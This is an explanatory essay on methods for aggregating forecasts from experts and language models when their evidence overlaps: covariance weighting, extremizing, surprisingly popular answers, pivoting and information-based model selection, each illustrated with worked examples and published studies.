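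Hiding running totals keeps later answers as informative as early ones, which is why Estimize switched to blind forecasting. A questionnaire should also let people say that they don't know. In the experiment from *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, participants who first said they were unsure learned more from the group than those who confidently gave a wrong answer.

Asking experts for their sources helps correct for shared evidence, which private answers do not remove. In the example of the 25 experts, each one averages a public report with one observation of their own. If the report's estimate is 2050 and an expert answers 2046, that expert's own observation must have been 2042. An organiser who recovers all 25 observations this way can count the report once, which cuts the typical error from 5.1 to 2.0 years. Few real experts could say exactly how much weight they gave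 a report, but even a list of main sources shows who relied on the same ones. The list is best collected before any discussion, because groups tend to dwell on what everyone already knows. Tausczik and Boons consider this bias a risk for online crowds too in *Distributed Knowledge in Crowds*.

Reasons can also contain information that the numbers lack. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 forecast groups of logically related questions, then trained a smaller model to revise each group's forecasts together. The revisions lowered the mean squared error by 9.3 percent on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, but by only 2.7 percent when the smaller model saw the forecasts without GPT-5.1's reasoning.

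### Weighting by error covariance

If some judges overlap more than others, a plain average gives the overlapping ones too much influence. Suppose three judges are equally good, each with an error variance of 1. Two have errors that correlate at 0.9, and the third is independent. The average of the correlated pair has a variance of 0.95, so it is only slightly more accurate than the third judge alone. Weighting the pair's average and the third judge in inverse proportion to their variances gives the three judges weights of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.49 (rounded). The weighted average has a variance of 0.49, compared with 0.53 for equal weights.

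For any number of judges, the weights that minimise the variance are

$$\mathbf w=\frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1}{\mathbf 1^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1}$$

where Σ is the table of the judges' error variances and covariances and **1** is a column of ones. The formula assumes that each judge's errors average zero and that the table is correct.

In practice, organisers have to estimate the table from past errors, and small mistakes in it can change the weights a lot. Two equally good experts whose errors correlate at 0.9 should each get half the weight. But if one happens to look 10 percent less accurate, the formula gives that expert 4 percent and the other 96 percent. If the apparent gap is 20 percent, the weights are −29 and 129 percent, and the weighted average is worse than either expert alone. With 20 past questions, an apparent gap of 10 percent or more would arise by chance about 30 percent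 of the time. For a panel of 25, organisers also have to estimate 25 variances and 300 covariances.

This instability may help explain why Kohli's reweighting of nine model judges improved results on one dataset and worsened them on another. More data makes learned weights more useful. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) formed 1,121 pairs from 70 language-model forecasters on ForecastBench. Both members of each pair were less accurate than the best model in their comparison group. With equal weights, 6.2 percent of the pairs matched or beat that model, compared with 28.1 percent when the weights were learned from roughly 500 to 1,500 resolved items. Combining five models instead of two brought little further gain.

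Some of that improvement may come from correcting forecasts that were too high or too low overall, rather than from better weighting. The learned weights could make this correction because they didn't have to add up to one. Peng and colleagues report that correcting individual models doesn't generally explain their results. However, they split the items at random, so closely related items could end up in both the training and the test data.

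Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models to forecast questions from the prediction market Manifold. He fitted weights for the models on 160 earlier questions and tested them on 94 that resolved after the models' training data ended. The weighted forecast had a mean squared error of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for the plain average. Nine models received negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast. The size of a model's weight was more closely related to the independence of its errors (correlation 0.48) than to its accuracy (−0.08), which Douven takes as evidence that the gain came from diversity.

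But a forecast of 50 percent on every question would have scored 0.25. The plain average was worse than that, and the weighted forecast was only slightly better, so much of the gain may come from pulling overconfident forecasts back towards 50 percent. Douven's own simplified formula also suggests this, because it scored 0.243 even though it uses only two models and can't produce a forecast below 27 or above 73 percent. With 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 could also be due to chance.

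### Extremizing

A weighted average with no negative weights always lies within the range of the individual forecasts, but the right forecast sometimes lies outside it. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, and each finds separate evidence that makes an event 70 percent likely. Their average is 70 percent, but someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, and get about 84 percent. Satopää and Ungar (2015) proved more generally that a weighted average of different forecasts doesn't behave like a forecast based on the forecasters' combined information.

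Extremizing corrects for this by pushing the combined forecast further from its starting point. If ō is the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds and o₀ is the odds before anyone had evidence, the extremized odds are

$$\hat o=o_0\left(\frac{\bar o}{o_0}\right)^{d}$$

With even starting odds, d = 2 squares the odds and turns 70 percent into 84 percent, which is right for the two forecasters with separate evidence. If both had read the same report, the right power would be 1 and the answer would stay at 70 percent. For 25 forecasters with entirely separate evidence, the right power would be 25. When forecasters have both shared and separate evidence, no single power is exactly right, because the shared evidence should count once and each forecaster's separate evidence should count in full.

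Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) add in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* that random errors pull an average of probabilities towards 50 percent, since nobody can answer above 100 or below 0. If the right answer is 95 percent and three people say 80, 95 and 99, their mean is 91 percent. Their median is 95 percent, and averaging their log odds gives almost exactly the same forecast, so this reason for making forecasts more extreme applies mainly to plain averages.

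The starting odds matter a lot for rare events. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* points out that extremizing should move a forecast away from the prior probability, not towards whichever of 0 and 1 is nearer. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median expert gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100. Squaring those odds lowers the figure to 0.1 percent. But if the experts had all started at 1 percent and separate evidence had raised their estimates to 3 percent, squaring the factor by which their odds rose would give about 9 percent. Nobody knows whether the experts had a common starting point, or what it was.

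Choosing the power is difficult too. Satopää and colleagues (2014) cite several studies in which extremizing improved forecasts, including forecasts of international events. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* reports that one of these studies found the best power for geopolitical questions to be between about 1.2 and 3.9. A power of 1.2 changes 70 percent to 73 percent, while 3.9 changes it to 96 percent. The post objects that researchers can pick a power that happens to suit their data.

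Results for language models are mixed. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that extremizing made a system's forecasts significantly more accurate. Platt scaling, which fits both a power and an overall shift to resolved questions, did slightly better. But when Yuan and colleagues multiplied the log odds of their GPT-5.1 forecasts by a fixed √3, the mean squared error rose by 1.7 percent. Averaging log odds usually gives more extreme forecasts than averaging probabilities, and in Douven's test it raised the error for the ten commercially hosted models from 0.312 to 0.360. Extremizing makes overconfident forecasts worse, regardless of the evidence behind them.

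It can also make related forecasts contradict each other. If a panel gives 60, 20 and 20 percent to three periods in which a milestone might arrive, squaring the odds of each changes the figures to 69, 6 and 6 percent, which no longer add up to 100.

### Surprisingly popular answers

Organisers can look for signs of shared evidence by asking people what they expect others to answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose choosing the answer that is more popular than people predict:

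$$\text{chosen answer}=\text{the one with the largest (actual share}-\text{predicted share)}$$

In one test, people had to say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It isn't, but many people think so because it is large and historically important. Suppose everyone knows that 90 percent would say yes if it were the capital, and 60 percent would say yes even if it weren't. People who are fairly sure it is the capital predict that close to 90 percent will say yes, and people who know better predict a share closer to 60. The average prediction must fall between the two, for example at 79 percent. If 60 percent then say yes, the correct answer, "no", wins because 40 percent chose it and only 21 percent were predicted to.

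The surprisingly popular method assumes that people have a good idea of how others would answer, whichever answer is true, and that some people have better evidence than others. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *Better wisdom from crowds* (2017) reports tests on state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices, in which the method made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. The economist Aurélien Baillon, who was not involved in the research, noted that if people have no idea what others think and their predictions split evenly, the surprisingly popular answer is the majority's answer. The method also can't correct a misconception that everybody shares.

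The surprisingly popular rule, which picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted, may suit language models less well. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, proved that if models' answers are independent once the right answer is fixed, the rule gives the right answer a smaller average lead than a majority vote does. In a simulation with two options and four models that were right 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent of the time, the majority was right 85.1 percent of the time and the surprisingly popular answer 79.9 percent. Independent models have no shared misconception for the rule to correct, so this test is unfavourable to it. Ai and colleagues calculated the predicted votes from how often the models agreed on other questions, so they didn't test whether models can predict one another's answers when asked.

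Their own methods use the same patterns of agreement differently. One estimates each model's accuracy x without an answer key and, for questions with K options, gives it a weight of

$$\ln\frac{(K-1)\,x}{1-x}$$

On a two-option question, a model that is right 90 percent of the time gets 5.4 times the weight of one that is right 60 percent of the time. With four fairly strong models, this weighting beat a majority vote by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points on three datasets. Models with the same blind spots can look accurate because they agree often, but the method still beat a majority vote when Ai and colleagues used eight models, two from each of four families.

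### Pivoting

For numerical estimates, Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, ask people for their own answer and for their guess at the average of everyone else's. If f is the mean answer and g is the mean guess, their simplest rule, minimal pivoting, is

$$\text{pivoted estimate}=f+(f-g)$$

If the mean answer is 30 percent and people expected it to be 40 percent, the pivoted estimate is 20 percent.

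The rule works because people put too much emphasis on shared evidence when they guess what others will say. Suppose everyone gives weight w to their own evidence and 1 − w to shared evidence that points to s. In a large group, the errors in people's own evidence cancel, so the mean answer is f = (1 − w)s + wθ, where θ is the truth. Each person knows that the others have also seen s, but they can only use their own answer to guess where the others' evidence points. The mean guess is therefore g = (1 − w)s + wf. Subtracting one from the other gives f − g = w(θ − f), so

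$$\theta=f+\frac{f-g}{w}$$

Organisers don't know w. Minimal pivoting sets w to 1, which gives the smallest correction. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) doubles that correction, so 30 and 40 percent give 10 percent. In Palley and Soll's model, the doubled correction is the largest that is never expected to do worse than the plain mean in a large crowd.

For the 25 experts who share a report, w is one half, so each gives the report and their own observations equal weight. Suppose the report points to 2050, the truth is 2040 and the experts' own observations average 2040. Their mean answer is then 2045, and their mean guess of what the others will answer is 2047.5. Minimal pivoting gives 2042.5 and neutral pivoting gives 2040. Over many such questions, the typical error is 5.1 years for the plain mean, 2.9 for minimal pivoting and 2.0 for neutral pivoting, which is about as good as pooling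 all the evidence. These results assume that every expert reasons perfectly about the others.

Rilling compared the methods on data from 12 experiments. The table gives the root mean squared error for six of them.

| Task | Plain mean | Minimal pivoting | Neutral pivoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in pictured food | 419 | 399 | 382 |
| Grocery prices | 8.90 | 8.32 | 7.79 |
| Biased coins, everyone has separate evidence too | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
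| Biased coins, informed people share the same extra evidence | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Basketball winners, round of 64 | 0.434 | 0.431 | 0.431 |
| Basketball winners, round of 16 | 0.436 | 0.429 | 0.423 |

Neutral pivoting beat the plain mean in all 12 experiments, but in the basketball games, which are the closest to real forecasting, it reduced the error by only 1 to 3 percent. In the coin experiments, Palley and Soll found that minimal pivoting helped most when a coin's chance of heads was near 50 percent and least when it was near 0 or 100. That is a drawback for estimates of rare catastrophes. Pivoting can also produce impossible answers. If people's estimates average 5 percent and their guesses of others' estimates average 12 percent, the result is −2 percent, which an organiser would have to round up to zero.

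Pivoting also turns any misjudgment of other people into an error in the estimate. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of its risk. If a whole panel overestimates its colleagues' answers by ten points because of a false impression of them, minimal pivoting wrongly lowers the result by ten points. If panelists have already seen the group's average, they will repeat it as their guess of others' answers, and the correction disappears.

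The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has already asked its members to predict how one another will vote in 2030. But to use pivoting, the organisers would have to ask each expert for their own forecast and a guess at the other experts' current forecasts of the same thing.

### Choosing models for the information they add

With language models, engineers can decide whom to ask as well as how to combine the answers. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, build a panel one model at a time. At each step, they add the model j with the largest value of

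$$I(Y;X_j\mid X_S)$$

which is the information, in bits, that model j's answer X_j provides about the right answer Y once the answers X_S of the models already chosen are known.

Suppose a panel starts with a model that is right on 80 percent of true-or-false statements. A second model that always gives the same answers adds no information, while an independent model that is right only 75 percent of the time adds 0.12 bits. That independent model doesn't improve the panel's accuracy on its own, because the panel should still follow the stronger model when the two disagree. But if the panel adds another independent model that is also right 75 percent of the time, the two weaker models can outvote the first, and accuracy rises to 86 percent.

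Some forms of dependence are useful by this measure. If two models are each wrong 20 percent of the time but never on the same statement, they are right whenever they agree.

Turkmen and colleagues tested the method on medical questions, which they turned into true-or-false statements. The five models it chose from 12 were wrong 16.3 percent of the time as a panel, compared with 17.0 percent for the five most accurate models. Four of the five most accurate models came from OpenAI, while the method chose two from OpenAI and one each from three other developers. On general-knowledge questions, a panel of six chosen models was wrong 14.1 percent of the time, compared with 14.9 percent for the six most accurate. The gains over the best single model were also small, since it was wrong on about 17 percent of the medical statements and 15 percent of the general-knowledge ones.

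Choosing models mainly because they differ from the rest worked less well. A rule that rewarded accuracy but penalised any overlap soon added a model that was right on only 67 percent of the medical statements.

The method needs many labelled examples. Thirteen models can give 8,192 (2¹³) combinations of answers to a true-or-false statement, and Turkmen and colleagues had 8,000 labelled statements to learn what each combination meant. With all 13 models, the error rate on general knowledge rose to 17.1 percent, higher than that of the best model alone.

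Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested all 101 ways of drawing five forecasts from five models, with at most three from any one, on 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination used two forecasts from a model trained specifically for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate by itself, but leaving it out lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where a constant forecast of 50 percent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because other models gave similar forecasts. Aitchison and colleagues chose and scored the combinations on the same questions, and they treat the exact sizes of these differences as only indicative.

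### Combining forecasts that nobody can check yet

Most of these corrections depend on questions with known answers, which forecasts of AI in 2040 don't have.

| Method | Needs known answers? | Evidence on language models or AI forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance or other learned weights | Yes | Helped in large tests of model forecasts, mixed results for model judges |
| Extremizing | Yes, to choose the power | Improved one forecasting system and harmed another |
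| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Worse than a majority vote in a simulation of independent models |
| Pivoting | No | Rilling's tests cover only people, and none concern AI |
| Information-based selection | Yes | Small gains on exam questions |

Organisers could estimate weights from short-range questions and apply them to long-range ones. This assumes that experts who err together about next year's benchmark scores will also err together about 2040. There is some reason to doubt this, because in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants' accuracy on short-range questions had no significant correlation with their views on long-term risks.

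If experts list their sources, a rougher correction is possible without questions whose answers are already known. Suppose 15 of 25 experts based their forecasts on the same report and the other ten worked independently. If errors within the group of 15 correlate at 0.9, the plain average is worth only 2.9 independent judgments. Averaging the 15 first and counting the result as one expert among 11 raises that to 11.1, almost exactly the same as with the best possible weights. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar procedure for language models, in which models first vote within clusters.

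Organisers have to guess how strongly a shared source correlates people's errors, but they can calculate how much a wrong guess would reduce accuracy. If the errors of the 15 experts who share a source were actually independent, the plain average would be as accurate as one of 25 independent judgments, and counting the 15 as one would reduce that to 12.
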